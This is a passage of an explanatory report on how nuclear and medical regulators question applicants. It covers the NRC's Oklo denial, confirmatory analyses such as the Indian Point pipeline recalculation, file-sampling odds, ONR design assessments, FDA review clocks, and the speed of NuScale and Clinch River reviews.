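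In a third RAI, the staff asked Oklo to show that it had searched comprehensively for events that could start an accident, including during start-up and shutdown.

#### What Oklo answered

Oklo submitted its answers on 30 October. Oklo (2020) argued that the definition of safety-related equipment applied only to reactors cooled by ordinary water and that the NRC should not apply it piecemeal to others. The NRC had quoted only part of the definition, omitting a clause about the pressure boundary that contains a reactor's coolant. Oklo also said that nothing in Aurora needed to be safety-related, because none of the extreme hypothetical releases it had analysed came close to the dose limit. When the staff asked about the quality of back-up barriers that Oklo's accident analysis did not rely on, Oklo replied that "additional details will not be provided" in the safety report at that time.

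Oklo (2020) answered a request for additional information about its search for accidents by referring the staff to its safety report and to two files in its electronic reading room: a summary of its method and a spreadsheet of the events it had considered. It proposed no change to the application. Relying on the reading room was a poor way to answer the request, because files there are not on the docket.

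The staff replied in November. According to the NRC's *Oklo Power LLC Extension of Step 1 Technical Review* (2020), Oklo's answers had improved the staff's understanding but did not let them define the scope of a full review. Oklo had agreed to add controls on how it measured fuel temperature, and the staff had closed the question of which regulations applied. But the staff still wanted a systematic search for possible accidents, and criteria for ruling an event out as "not mechanistically possible".

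The staff also disputed Oklo's assumption that the metal fuel would retain practically all its radioactive products because less than 1% of its atoms would undergo fission. They pointed to data from an older test reactor that seemed to show some release at about 1%, and asked Oklo for evidence. The assumption mattered because Oklo wanted exemptions from some requirements, including those on emergency planning. Oklo had argued that the emergency planning exemption was justified mainly because Aurora contained so little radioactive material that no postulated accident would exceed the dose criteria. The staff still considered that exemption dependent on the analysis of the maximum credible accident.

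#### The denial

In December 2020, Oklo asked the NRC to pause the review and stop preparing RAIs. Under the 2026 fee instruction, a request like this could count as applicant failure. In July 2021, Oklo submitted two topical reports on the unsettled topics. The staff found them too conceptual for a detailed review. The staff listed eight areas where they needed more information, held three public meetings in September, and warned Oklo that some of its planned revisions looked inadequate. Oklo sent revised reports in October. The staff concluded that these contained no new substantive information, and on 6 January 2022 the NRC rejected the reports and denied the application.

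The NRC made no finding about whether Aurora was safe. It denied the application without prejudice, which left Oklo free to apply again.

Section 2.108 refers to an applicant that "fails to respond". Oklo had responded, but the NRC treated answers without enough substance as a failure to supply information. This reading seems necessary for RAIs to have any force, since otherwise an applicant could keep its application pending by sending back anything at all. It also gives the NRC a lot of discretion, because the staff decide how much substance is enough.

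It is harder to judge whether the staff asked for too much. In a December 2020 letter, Oklo complained that the NRC had built its rules around water-cooled reactors. A reactor this small probably does need less analysis than a large one. But the staff suggested several ways to identify possible accidents and invited Oklo to propose others, rather than insisting on the methods used for large plants. Oklo had taken part in a trial of a method designed for reactors like Aurora, then chose its own approach. In Oklo's defence, the NRC did not formally endorse that method until June 2020, three months after Oklo applied.

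Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, was disappointed with how the NRC had communicated. According to Morning Consult, he said the agency had seemed enthusiastic at their last meeting, in November 2021. He expected the denial to delay the licence by a few months and still planned to start Aurora by 2025. The NRC's written record shows that staff had been telling Oklo since June 2020 what was missing, which makes the denial less surprising.

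NucNet quoted DeWitte as saying that Oklo had responded promptly to every request. Oklo sent its reply about safety-related equipment a week after the date in the NRC's request, although applicants can ask for more time. In its denial, the NRC objected mainly to information missing from Oklo's answers. Later in 2022, Oklo sent the NRC a plan for discussions before a new application.

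## When do the staff redo a calculation themselves, and how much can a sample reveal?

NRC staff sometimes do their own calculation and compare the result with the applicant's. This is called a confirmatory analysis, and it can be anything from a spreadsheet to a computer model of the whole reactor.

The staff first need the applicant's inputs, such as pipe sizes, valve timings and reactor power. They take these from the application and can ask for any that are missing in a request for additional information (RAI). They then run their own program with these inputs for some of the cases the applicant analysed, and compare the results. According to the NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), they can also review the applicant's input files, output files and code, or give the work to contractors.

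If the staff's result differs significantly from the applicant's, the staff can't just substitute their own. They have to send a request for additional information (RAI) asking the applicant to explain the difference on the docket. Agreement between the two results makes the staff more confident, but they can't base a finding on it alone.

### The NRC's own codes

The NRC's *Computer Codes* lists more than 30 programs. The main one for coolant is TRACE, which models how water and steam behave during a pipe break or other upset. Staff could use it to check a peak cladding temperature like those in the AP1000 application. They also have MELCOR for severe accidents, in which the core is damaged. According to the Department of Energy's *MELCOR*, Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, owns the code and developed it for the NRC. World Nuclear News' *Sandia extends computer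 modelling code to advanced reactors* (2021) reports that Sandia has since been extending it to reactors with other fuels and coolants.

A code that works well for one accident may be wrong for another. Before using TRACE on boiling water reactors running at 120% of their original power, NRC research staff examined whether TRACE and PARCS, a program that models the chain reaction, could handle an upset in which the control rods fail to shut the reactor down.

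### When a second calculation is worth the trouble

In October 2016, Jennifer Uhle, a senior NRC manager, sent staff the memorandum *Effective Use of Request for Additional Information, Audit, and Confirmatory Analysis*, which covers applications for new reactors. *Effective Use of Requests for Additional Information in New Reactor Licensing Reviews* (Brown, 2018) updated the memorandum's expectations for RAIs. The job aid, also from October 2016, gives practical criteria for recalculating.

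Staff recalculate when a design has novel features that the NRC has little experience of approving, or when an applicant departs from an accepted method and its justification raises fundamental concerns. They may also need to confirm how equipment would respond to an accident, or whether the applicant has followed the rules and guidance. These last two grounds could cover almost any safety calculation, so a lot depends on the reviewer's judgement. The branch chief should approve each confirmatory analysis, including why the staff can't rely on the application or why recalculating would be more effective.

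When deciding whether to redo a calculation, reviewers also consider the margin, the importance of the equipment, how cautious the applicant's assumptions are, and whether the NRC has already approved the method. Other things being equal, Beaver Valley's small-break result for Unit 2 would be a better candidate than the Unit 1 result, which had a much larger margin.

The NRC tells staff not to recalculate merely because the Standard Review Plan calls for it. When they recalculate, they should run only a sample of the applicant's cases and use realistic assumptions rather than cautious ones.

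The comparison is harder to interpret when the staff use more realistic assumptions than the applicant. Suppose an applicant makes cautious assumptions and calculates 2,000 °F, while the staff make realistic ones and get 1,800 °F. The staff would expect their number to be lower, but they don't know exactly how much lower, so they might not notice a mistake that made the applicant's result 50 °F too low.

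Reading the files can also turn up problems that staff would miss if they only reran the numbers in TRACE. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, applied to build a BWRX-300 reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. According to the NRC's *Safety Analyses*, a chapter of the staff's 2026 findings, staff noticed during an audit that the labels on several engineering calculations referred to a plant under construction in Ontario. TVA confirmed by letter that both plants use the same standard design, and the staff accepted the files.

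### The pipeline at Indian Point

One unusually well-documented recalculation concerns a gas pipeline. In 2014, the pipeline company Algonquin wanted to lay a 42-inch pipe across the grounds of Indian Point, a nuclear plant about 24 miles north of New York City. Entergy, the licensee, had to assess what would happen if the pipe burst. It concluded that the plant would be safe and that the change did not need the NRC's approval.

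NRC staff checked this conclusion during an inspection rather than an application review, but an NRC specialist did what he called independent confirmatory calculations. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General later reconstructed them in *Concerns Pertaining to Gas Transmission Lines*.

Entergy had calculated how far the damage from a fire or explosion could reach and compared that with the distance to the plant's equipment. Only a weather tower and a storage building for steam generators were too close. Entergy said it could get weather data another way, and that damage to the storage building would not raise radiation doses above the limits.

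The NRC specialist did four calculations for the point where the buried pipe would come closest to the plant. He varied the rate at which gas escaped and the credit he gave for protective features, such as thicker pipe and concrete mats:

| Run | Gas release rate | Credit for protective features | Equipment inside the secured area | Equipment outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximum | None | Too close | Too close |
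| 2 | Maximum | 65% | Too close | Too close |
| 3 | Average | None | Far enough | Too close |
| 4 | Average | 65% | Far enough | Far enough |

The staff reviewer stopped once everything passed. When investigators asked him for the basis of the 65% credit and the average release rate, he said, "That is my call. That is my assumption." His branch chief said he seemed to have worked backwards from the result he wanted. A senior manager objected that the protective features were meant to prevent a rupture, not to reduce the force of a blast.

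The credit made a large difference. In the NRC's formula for explosions, the safe distance is proportional to the cube root of the explosive mass. If the specialist cut the mass of gas by 65%, the safe distance shrank by about 30%, because the cube root of 0.35 is about 0.7.

Run 1 was probably the most useful of the four. Its result for equipment inside the secured area differed from Entergy's, and the staff could have asked Entergy why. Entergy had also counted the protective features, which may explain part of the difference.

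Entergy and the specialist also shared some doubtful assumptions. Both assumed that valves three miles apart would close within three minutes of a rupture. The pipeline's operator told investigators that it would close valves about 14 miles apart, and that this would take at least six minutes after it detected a leak. A member of the public had challenged the three-minute figure, but the NRC never checked it with the operator.

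Both also used ALOHA, a program that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) wrote for emergency crews responding to chemical spills. NOAA said ALOHA was not meant for explosions of gas at such high pressure and estimated that it had understated the mass of gas by about 9%. By the cube-root rule, correcting this would lengthen the safe distance by only about 3%, so the unsupported credit mattered much more.

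The NRC had no quality assurance process for this kind of calculation. The engineer it assigned as peer reviewer thought others at the agency were better qualified, and he looked mainly at Entergy's analysis. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which relied heavily on the NRC's work, approved the pipeline in March 2015. In its order, the commission incorrectly said that the NRC had not counted the protective features.

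After the Inspector General's inquiry, the NRC ordered a new review in February 2020 by staff and outside experts who had not worked on the original. Doane (2020), the NRC's executive director, told New York State that a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had checked their work. The team found that both Entergy and the NRC had made some optimistic assumptions, according to World Nuclear News' *Indian Point faces no risk from gas pipeline, says NRC*. The team still concluded that the plant would remain safe, partly because a modern pipeline like this one was very unlikely to rupture nearby. It also recommended that Entergy revisit its assumptions (NRC, 2020).

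The conclusion therefore stood, but partly for a different reason. The specialist had tried to show that an explosion would not reach important equipment, while the new team relied partly on an explosion being unlikely.

### How independent is the second calculation?

At Indian Point, the specialist repeated two of Entergy's choices, the valve timing and the program. Reactor calculations can overlap in similar ways.

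The most obvious overlap between the two calculations is their inputs, since the staff usually take the design data from the application. If the applicant has the wrong pipe length, both calculations will use it, so they can agree and both be wrong.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), another government research centre, also gives both the NRC and the industry figures for the radioactive material in a core and the heat it produces after shutdown (decay heat), according to ORNL's *accident analysis*. An error in the decay heat figures could affect the applicant's result and the staff's in the same direction.

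The applicant's code and the NRC's can also be related. The NRC built TRACE by combining and extending three of its older programs, TRAC-P, TRAC-B and RELAP. Westinghouse's WCOBRA/TRAC, which it used for the AP1000, also descends from the TRAC family, as does TRACG, the code for the Clinch River reactor. Companies and the NRC have changed their versions greatly, so a shared ancestor doesn't mean a shared error. But if both codes still use the same old heat-transfer equation, running the second code will not reveal a fault in that equation.

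Outsiders can also request TRACE from the NRC. If an applicant used it for its own analysis and the staff ran it again, the staff would be testing the applicant's inputs and modelling choices, but hardly the code itself. Sharing a code does let more users find mistakes in it. Other countries receive the NRC's coolant codes under information-exchange agreements, and in return they test the codes and report errors.

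Even two unrelated codes may depend on the same few experiments. The Clinch River reactor would circulate its cooling water without pumps, as hot water rises and cooler water sinks. Few boiling water reactors have worked this way, so operating data are lacking, and another computer run would not supply them. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called this lack of data a "validation data gap" and said that tests at the first plant would have to confirm the analyses of the reactor's stability.

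A confirmatory analysis is probably best at catching mistakes that only the applicant made, such as a typing error in an input file or a bug in its own code. To catch a wrong assumption that both calculations share, someone has to check it against an outside source, for example by phoning the pipeline operator.

### What are the odds of opening a flawed file?

Staff recalculate only some cases and read only some of the files behind the rest. As a hypothetical example of how much a sample can reveal, suppose an application relies on 200 calculations, four of them have a serious flaw, and the staff pick 20 at random to read.

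The staff leave 180 files unread. The chance that a particular flawed file is among them is 180 out of 200. If it is, the chance that the next flawed file is also unread is 179 out of 199, and so on for all four:

Chance of opening at least one flawed file = 1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 35%

If *k* of *N* files are flawed and the staff read *n* chosen at random, the chance that they read at least one flawed file is 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

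So the staff would miss all four flaws about two times in three. They would need to read 105 files, more than half the total, to have a 95% chance of opening at least one flawed file. Random samples work better when flaws are common. If 20 of the 200 files were flawed, reading 20 would give an 89% chance of opening at least one flawed file.

A clean sample can also leave many flawed files undetected. If the staff read 20 of the 200 files at random and find no flaws, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than 27 of the 200 are flawed, assuming they would have noticed any flaw in the files they read.

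NRC reviewers don't pick files at random, though. The NRC has had guidance since 2019 on using risk estimates to decide how to review an application. Suppose the staff identify the 50 calculations that look riskiest. They could read 20 of those, or split their effort by reading ten of the 50 and ten of the other 150. The chance of opening at least one flawed file then depends on where the flaws are:

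| Where the four flaws are | 20 at random from all 200 | 20 from the riskiest 50 | 10 from the riskiest 50, 10 from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in the riskiest 50, one elsewhere | 35% | 79% | 53% |
| None in the riskiest 50 | 35% | 0% | 24% |

Choosing files by risk more than doubles the staff's odds of finding a flaw if they are right about where the flaws are, but they will find none if they are completely wrong. Reading a few of the other files gives some protection against a bad guess. Concentrating on risky files makes sense even if they contain no more flaws than the others, because a mistake in a calculation with a small margin is more likely to matter.

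These figures are all chances of opening a flawed file, and the reviewer still has to notice the flaw. If a reviewer notices half of the flaws in the files they open, the 35% falls to about 19%. Reviewers may notice fewer than half of some kinds of flaw. NRC staff saw Entergy's three-minute assumption and used it themselves. A reviewer who looked only at the final temperatures could easily miss a coding mistake like the one in Westinghouse's HOTSPOT program.

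The example also treats flaws as separate, but real ones may be connected. If one code error affected 50 of the 200 calculations, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one of the 50. But the error might be harder to recognise, because the affected files would agree with each other. No sample can include a calculation the applicant never did, such as an analysis of an accident it failed to think of.

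## How do other safety regulators question an applicant?

British nuclear inspectors can find some of the calculations an applicant failed to do by working out which topics a submission should cover before they read much of it, then looking for what is missing. In *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) tells inspectors to avoid "passive reading" because omissions are often the most serious faults and the applicant usually does not mention them.

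These inspectors work for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Since 2007, ONR has also run the Generic Design Assessment, in which it examines a reactor design before anyone applies to build it on a particular site. The applicant, normally the reactor's designer, pays ONR's costs. The assessment is voluntary and its result is not legally binding, according to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024). A successful designer still benefits, because ONR will not re-examine at the site stage what it has already assessed, unless the design changes.

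The designer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British law requires the designer to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Meeting a fixed limit such as 2,200 °F may therefore not be enough, and an inspector can ask why the designer did not do more.

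The assessment has three steps. ONR and the designer first spend about 12 months agreeing on the scope and finding gaps in the documents. ONR next spends about 12 months looking for fundamental problems that could rule out the design, then about 24 months examining samples of the detailed evidence. A designer can stop after the second step and receive a statement of ONR's views. If the designer completes all three steps, ONR can accept the design for ten years, accept it on an interim basis with listed problems still to solve, or reject it.

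### Queries, observations and issues

ONR has three grades of question, and the designer has to do more work for the higher ones:

| Grade | When ONR raises it | What the designer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory query | ONR wants clarification or more information, and may not suspect a fault | Answer |
| Regulatory observation | ONR sees a potential shortfall | Agree a resolution plan and do new work |
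| Regulatory issue | ONR sees a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance | Agree a resolution plan and do new work, or risk refusal |

A resolution plan sets out the work the designer intends to do and how long it should take, but the designer may later choose another way to fix the problem. If the designer answers a query badly, ONR can raise the matter again at a higher grade, as an observation or an issue. Inspectors can also start at one of these higher grades. An NRC request for additional information (RAI) has no such grades, so the NRC can use the same kind of request for a missing table heading and a doubtful accident model.

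Most questions stay at the lowest grade. ONR assessed the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, between 2017 and 2022 and raised 1,681 queries, 56 observations and no issues, according to its *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022). The designers made 95 changes to the reactor because of work done for the assessment.

A regulatory observation can take more than a year to close. On 19 June 2025, ONR raised one with Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a small reactor, about how its designers had considered ordinary workplace hazards. ONR gave the company three weeks to acknowledge the observation and seven weeks to agree a resolution plan (*Demonstration of consideration of conventional health and safety risks*, 2025). It accepted the finished work almost 14 months after raising the observation (*Closure of Regulatory Observation RO-RRSMR-011*, 2026).

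Outsiders can follow this exchange more easily than an NRC audit. ONR's *Regulatory observations and resolution plans* lists the Rolls-Royce observations beside the company's plans and any closure letters, so readers can see which remain open. ONR also commits to publishing issues and its assessment reports, with commercial and security details removed. It makes no such explicit commitment for queries, which are far more numerous.

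Some assessments end with observations still open. In December 2025, ONR completed a two-step assessment of the BWRX-300, the reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build at Clinch River. ONR's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300 Step 2 Summary Report* (2025) lists three observations, including one about pipe breaks that operators could not isolate. The designer had agreed plans for all three, and ONR found no fundamental shortfall. But the designer did not intend to go on to the third step, so a future British project would have to supply the remaining evidence.

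### How inspectors choose what to read

ONR inspectors normally read the main claims broadly and then sample the supporting evidence. They concentrate on parts of the design that are most important to safety, new, or highly uncertain, but also sample some less important areas. For the BWRX-300, they largely skipped methods that ONR had already accepted for a related Japanese design and spent more time on new features, such as the system that removes heat when the reactor is cut off from its turbine.

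Dallas also recommends a "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow subject and follows it through several layers of references to the test or data that supports a claim. For example, an inspector might start with a claim about cladding temperature, find the heat transfer equation in the code manual, and then check whether the original experiments covered the same pressures.

A slice like this is good at finding faults with a common cause. If a designer has misused an old experiment, it may have done so in dozens of calculations, and tracing one of them back to its sources could expose the error in all of them. The slice is unlikely to find a typing mistake in a file it doesn't cover. Dallas accepts that inspectors short of time may have to sample fewer subjects, but does not allow them to examine each one less thoroughly.

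Inspectors can sometimes accept a spoken assurance without documents, for instance when the designer's engineer is competent and authorised to confirm a plain fact, or when the safety case does not depend on the point. The inspector must then record the assurance and who gave it. If the point is central to the safety case, the designer must supply evidence. An NRC reviewer has less freedom, since anything that supports a finding has to go on the docket.

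ONR may also run its own calculations or hire contractors to run them, and it charges the designer for the contractors. It can recalculate even if it sees nothing wrong with the designer's analysis.

### The AP1000 in Britain

Westinghouse entered the British process in 2007 with the AP1000, which the NRC had already certified. ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017) describes the review that followed.

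Westinghouse sent its first British safety report in December 2008. ONR found that it did not form a coherent safety case and relied too much on a European design document, which was based heavily on one written for the NRC. A revision in April 2009 made only editorial changes, and ONR thought the next one, in December, still relied too heavily on the earlier material. Westinghouse submitted another version on 30 March 2011, too late for ONR to assess before the final step ended.

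ONR gave the design interim acceptance in December 2011, with 51 "GDA issues" that it judged significant but solvable. Westinghouse had to solve them before ONR would consider allowing safety-related construction to start. Westinghouse then paused the assessment until 2014.

One of the 51 concerned a safety system that works without pumps. If the reactor loses its normal cooling but its pipes stay intact, a heat exchanger inside a large water tank removes the decay heat. Some of the water boils off, and the system depends on enough of the steam condensing and draining back. Westinghouse had assumed a figure for the water lost on the way, and ONR found too little evidence for it.

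The problem affected AP1000s everywhere. Westinghouse ran physical tests, changed the plant and its analysis methods, and revised its claims about how the reactor could stay safely shut down. ONR and the NRC both reviewed this work and exchanged views, and ONR judged that the two reviews had strongly influenced Westinghouse's final position. ONR had questioned a basic assumption in a design that the NRC had already certified, which is a good argument for having a second regulator review a design. It doesn't show that ONR's procedure is better, because the NRC might equally have found problems that ONR would have missed.

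World Nuclear News' *UK regulator reports 'slippage' in assessment of AP1000 design* reported that Westinghouse's response time for one ONR query had stretched to more than 12 months. At the time, ONR was having trouble with the programme for an issue about explosive valves, which use a small charge to open. ONR had no fixed deadline after which it had to refuse the design, so the work took longer.

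ONR closed the first of the 51 issues in October 2016 and the last on 21 March 2017, and accepted the design three days later. The two periods of work compare as follows:

| | Work on the 51 issues, 2014–2017 | Whole assessment, 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to Westinghouse | About 500 | 2,003 |
| Documents | About 600 submitted | 3,300 assessed |
| Regulatory effort | Almost 6,000 days of ONR staff time | 29,000 days |
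| Findings left for a future licensee | 112 | 708 |

At 220 working days a year, 29,000 days is about 130 years of work for one person. ONR still left 708 "assessment findings" for whoever built the plant to resolve. Many such findings have to wait because they depend on the site, the operator or equipment that nobody has ordered yet. But a designer might also be tempted to use the category to put off a hard question. Nobody in Britain has had to resolve the AP1000 findings, because Toshiba gave up the only planned project, at Moorside in Cumbria, in 2018.

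In May 2026, British regulators announced a new framework for assessing designs faster in ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). The target is two years, excluding the preparatory first step, down from the three years that ONR had allowed for the second and third steps. According to ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*, designers will have to meet stricter conditions before an assessment starts, with a stable design and a full set of documents. Westinghouse's 2008 report would not have met these conditions. Some of the delay may therefore move to the period before the two years begin.

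### Medical devices: a letter that stops the clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and many medical devices. Most devices that need its permission go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer tries to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, counting only the days when it is working on the submission. By about the 60th day, the reviewer has to choose how to handle any remaining questions. The reviewer can settle small ones by phone or email while the clock runs. For larger ones, the FDA sends an additional-information letter, which puts the submission on hold and stops the clock.

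The manufacturer then has 180 calendar days to answer everything in the letter. If it misses the deadline, the FDA considers the submission withdrawn, and the manufacturer has to file a new one and pay another fee. If it answers in time, the clock continues from where it stopped. Suppose the FDA sends its letter on day 60, the manufacturer takes 150 days to reply, and the FDA decides 30 days later. The manufacturer has waited 240 days, but the FDA has met its 90-day goal because the 150 days don't count.

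An FDA question should look much like an NRC one, and a supervisor checks the letter before it goes out.

Stopping the clock keeps the FDA from having to decide on incomplete evidence because a manufacturer was slow. It also lets the FDA ask questions without the wait for answers counting against its 90-day goal. Partly for this reason, the FDA and the industry have also agreed on targets for the average total time, including the days on hold.

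### Drugs: questions while the clock runs

For a new drug, the FDA first takes 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA then aims to decide within ten months, or six for a priority review. Its reviewers send information requests throughout this period, often with deadlines of days or weeks. The review period doesn't pause while they wait for answers, but the FDA can extend it by three months if an answer contains a major new study or analysis.

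When the review ends without an approval, the FDA sends the company a complete response letter that lists the deficiencies it found and, where possible, recommends how to address them. Under section 314.110 of the FDA's regulations, the company can resubmit the application, withdraw it, or ask for a hearing. If the company does nothing for a year, the FDA may treat the application as withdrawn, after giving the company a chance to explain or ask for more time. The FDA aims to review a resubmission in two months if the changes are small and six if they are larger.

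For decades the FDA did not routinely publish these letters, so investors and patients often had only the company's account of why a drug had failed to win approval. In July 2025, the FDA released about 200 of them, mostly for products it had since approved. It released more that September and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them.

### Reanalysing the trial

A drug company sends the FDA much more of its raw data than a reactor designer sends the NRC. The application includes data on each patient in the main trials, such as the treatment, test results, side effects and date of leaving the trial. The company supplies the data in standard electronic formats and defines every variable so that FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis.

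They first check whether they can reproduce the company's main result. They then compare the analysis with the plan the company wrote before seeing the results, and test whether the conclusion depends on a doubtful choice, for example by leaving out one hospital or handling missing patients differently.

Missing patients can matter a great deal, as a hypothetical trial shows. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo:

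| | Improved | Did not improve | Left the trial early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Placebo | 50 | 45 | 5 |

If the company counts only patients who finished, 75% improved on the drug (60 of 80) and 53% on the placebo (50 of 95). Chance would be unlikely to produce that 22-point difference. But patients may have left because the drug made them ill or did not help. If the statistician counts everyone who left as a failure, the rates fall to 60% and 50%, and chance could easily explain the difference. A reviewer who had only the company's two summary percentages could not do this calculation.

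The FDA's reanalysis is a different kind of check from running TRACE on a reactor. FDA statisticians usually start from the same observations as the company, so they can find data that were wrongly excluded and conclusions that change under a different analysis, but they would have trouble spotting convincingly invented patients. To check the data, inspectors visit some of the hospitals and clinics and compare the company's records with the patients' files.

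Reanalysis can also leave experts divided. In March 2019, Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after an early analysis predicted that they would fail. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than those on placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive. Its statistical reviewer, who had the same patient data, did not, and outside advisers largely agreed with the statistician. The two sides disagreed mainly about which trial to believe, and recalculation could not settle that. In June 2021, the FDA approved the drug on a different basis, that it reduced a protein in the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

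### What each arrangement encourages

| | NRC | ONR design assessment | FDA, devices (510(k)) | FDA, drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the underlying data? | Mostly the applicant; staff read files in audits | Mostly the designer; ONR requests a sample | Mostly the manufacturer; the FDA gets test reports and some data | The FDA receives patient-level data; clinics keep the original records |
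| Does the clock stop for questions? | Not automatically, but late answers can delay the review | No; ONR can delay or extend a step | Yes, for an additional-information letter | No, though a major answer can add three months |
| What does silence cost? | Possible denial, and since 2026 possibly higher fees | A more serious grade of question, delay, or no acceptance | Withdrawal after 180 days | A likely complete response letter; withdrawal if the company then does nothing for a year |
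| What does the regulator publish? | Most RAIs and answers, audit reports and safety evaluations, without trade secrets | Observations, issues, resolution plans and assessment reports | Usually a summary after clearance, but not routinely the letter | Reviews of approved drugs and, since 2025, many complete response letters |
| Does it recalculate? | Sometimes, for selected cases | Sometimes, for selected cases | Sometimes | Routinely, for the main trials |

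An NRC applicant has reason to keep its application short and leave the details in its own files, since it can explain them in an audit and submit only what the staff need. This saves work if the files are good, but the applicant can discover late in the review that it has no file to support a claim.

ONR gives designers a reason to approach it early, while changes still cost little. Until the recent reforms, approaching it too early also had few drawbacks besides the fees. A designer could submit a weak safety case, learn from ONR's comments what a better one would need, and pause when money or customers ran short. Westinghouse did roughly this. Publishing the observations probably reduces the delay somewhat, because potential customers can see how long each one has been open.

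Device manufacturers know they will probably get one long pause to fix a submission, so some may file before finishing every test. They hope that the FDA will not ask for the missing tests or that they can finish them within the 180 days. A year-long test would not fit, so this gamble works only for small gaps in testing.

Drug companies have the strongest reason to get the analysis right before they apply, because FDA statisticians can rerun it and a complete response letter can delay sales by many months. So they often meet the FDA before the main trials to discuss what to measure and how to analyse it. FDA statisticians can rerun the analysis partly because most trials produce similar tables of patients, treatments and outcomes, which can be analysed with the same tools. A reactor application combines pipe models, material tests, software records and engineering judgement, and nobody could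 rerun all of that from one set of files.

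## Why have US reactor reviews become faster, and what might be lost?

The NRC took 41 months to review NuScale's first small reactor design and 22 months to review its second. It took less than 12 months to review the Tennessee Valley Authority's application to build a BWRX-300 at Clinch River. In all three reactors, ordinary water circulates through the core without pumps, so they make a fairer comparison than most.

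The applicants asked for different kinds of approval, though. NuScale applied for design certification for its first reactor, the US600, and for a standard design approval for the US460, which has more powerful modules. A standard design approval is a finding by NRC staff that a design meets the requirements, and later applicants can refer to it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) applied for a construction permit, which can leave some design questions open until the operating licence.

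Most of the dates below come from the NRC's *Chronology* of the US600 review, its *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents*, and its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026.

| | NuScale US600 | NuScale US460 | TVA Clinch River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval sought | Design certification | Standard design approval | Construction permit |
| Last part of application filed | 31 December 2016 | 1 January 2023 | 20 May 2025 |
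| Accepted for review | 23 March 2017 | 31 July 2023 | 9 July 2025 |
| Final safety evaluation | 28 August 2020 | 22 May 2025 | 25 June 2026 |
| Time since acceptance | 41 months | 22 months | 11½ months |
| Time since filing | 44 months | 29 months | 13 months |
| Staff time | Above early internal estimates | Below the expected cost | About 16,500 hours, against 25,000 planned |
| Main way of asking questions | RAIs, sometimes before an audit | Audits and RAIs | Weekly audit questions, then RAIs for what remained |

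The NRC finished all three reviews on time. It had planned 42 months for the US600, and it approved the US460 two months early. It planned a much shorter review for Clinch River than for the US600. The NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Schedule* (2025) gave November 2026 as the date for the final safety evaluation, and staff finished it five months early.

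### What slowed down the first NuScale review

NRC staff and managers who had worked on the US600 contributed more than 40 comments to *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). The report is the agency's own account, but it blames both NuScale and the NRC.

NuScale applied before it had finished the design. It had not completed the piping design or started some of the related analyses, so it did those calculations during the NRC's review. It had also left a valve out of its description of the emergency cooling system. When NuScale tested that system during the review, it had to make numerous changes, and both NuScale and the NRC spent far more time on the system than they had planned.

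A late design change causes more work than its size suggests. If a company alters a valve, the accident analyses that depend on it may change too, and reviewers then have to recheck analyses they had finished. The NRC listed 29 "highly challenging issues" in the US600 review, some of which were hard because the design was incomplete or the supporting information did not exist yet.

The NRC also used RAIs inefficiently. Staff sometimes sent an RAI and then held an audit about it, although auditing first might have shown them what to ask for, or that they did not need to ask. The NRC had proposed that NuScale answer RAIs within 30 days. NuScale asked for 60 and met that deadline only about 70% of the time for the application and 80% for its topical reports. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues, and they delayed the draft evaluation of important chapters, including the one on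 accidents. The NRC improved its guidance on RAIs during the review, but only after it had sent most of them.

Reviewers also worked in separate branches and did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole plant. For example, the US600 needs no safety-grade electrical supply, so staff could not sensibly judge the chapter on electric power until they had reviewed the safety systems and the accident analysis. NuScale and the NRC were still settling the plant's risk estimates during the review, which made it hard to use those estimates to decide what to review most closely.

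NuScale wanted a formal way to appeal when NRC staff and an applicant disagree about what a rule requires. Without one, it argued, each applicant faced more demands than the last, and nobody checked whether the added demands made plants safer. The NRC refused because appeals would take time and applicants can already take a dispute to senior managers or the commissioners. But a company may be reluctant to escalate a dispute with the people reviewing its application.

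Even after the 41-month NuScale review, the NRC staff left three design matters, including the integrity of the steam generator tubes, to later applications, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*.

### The US460 and the late start of the clock

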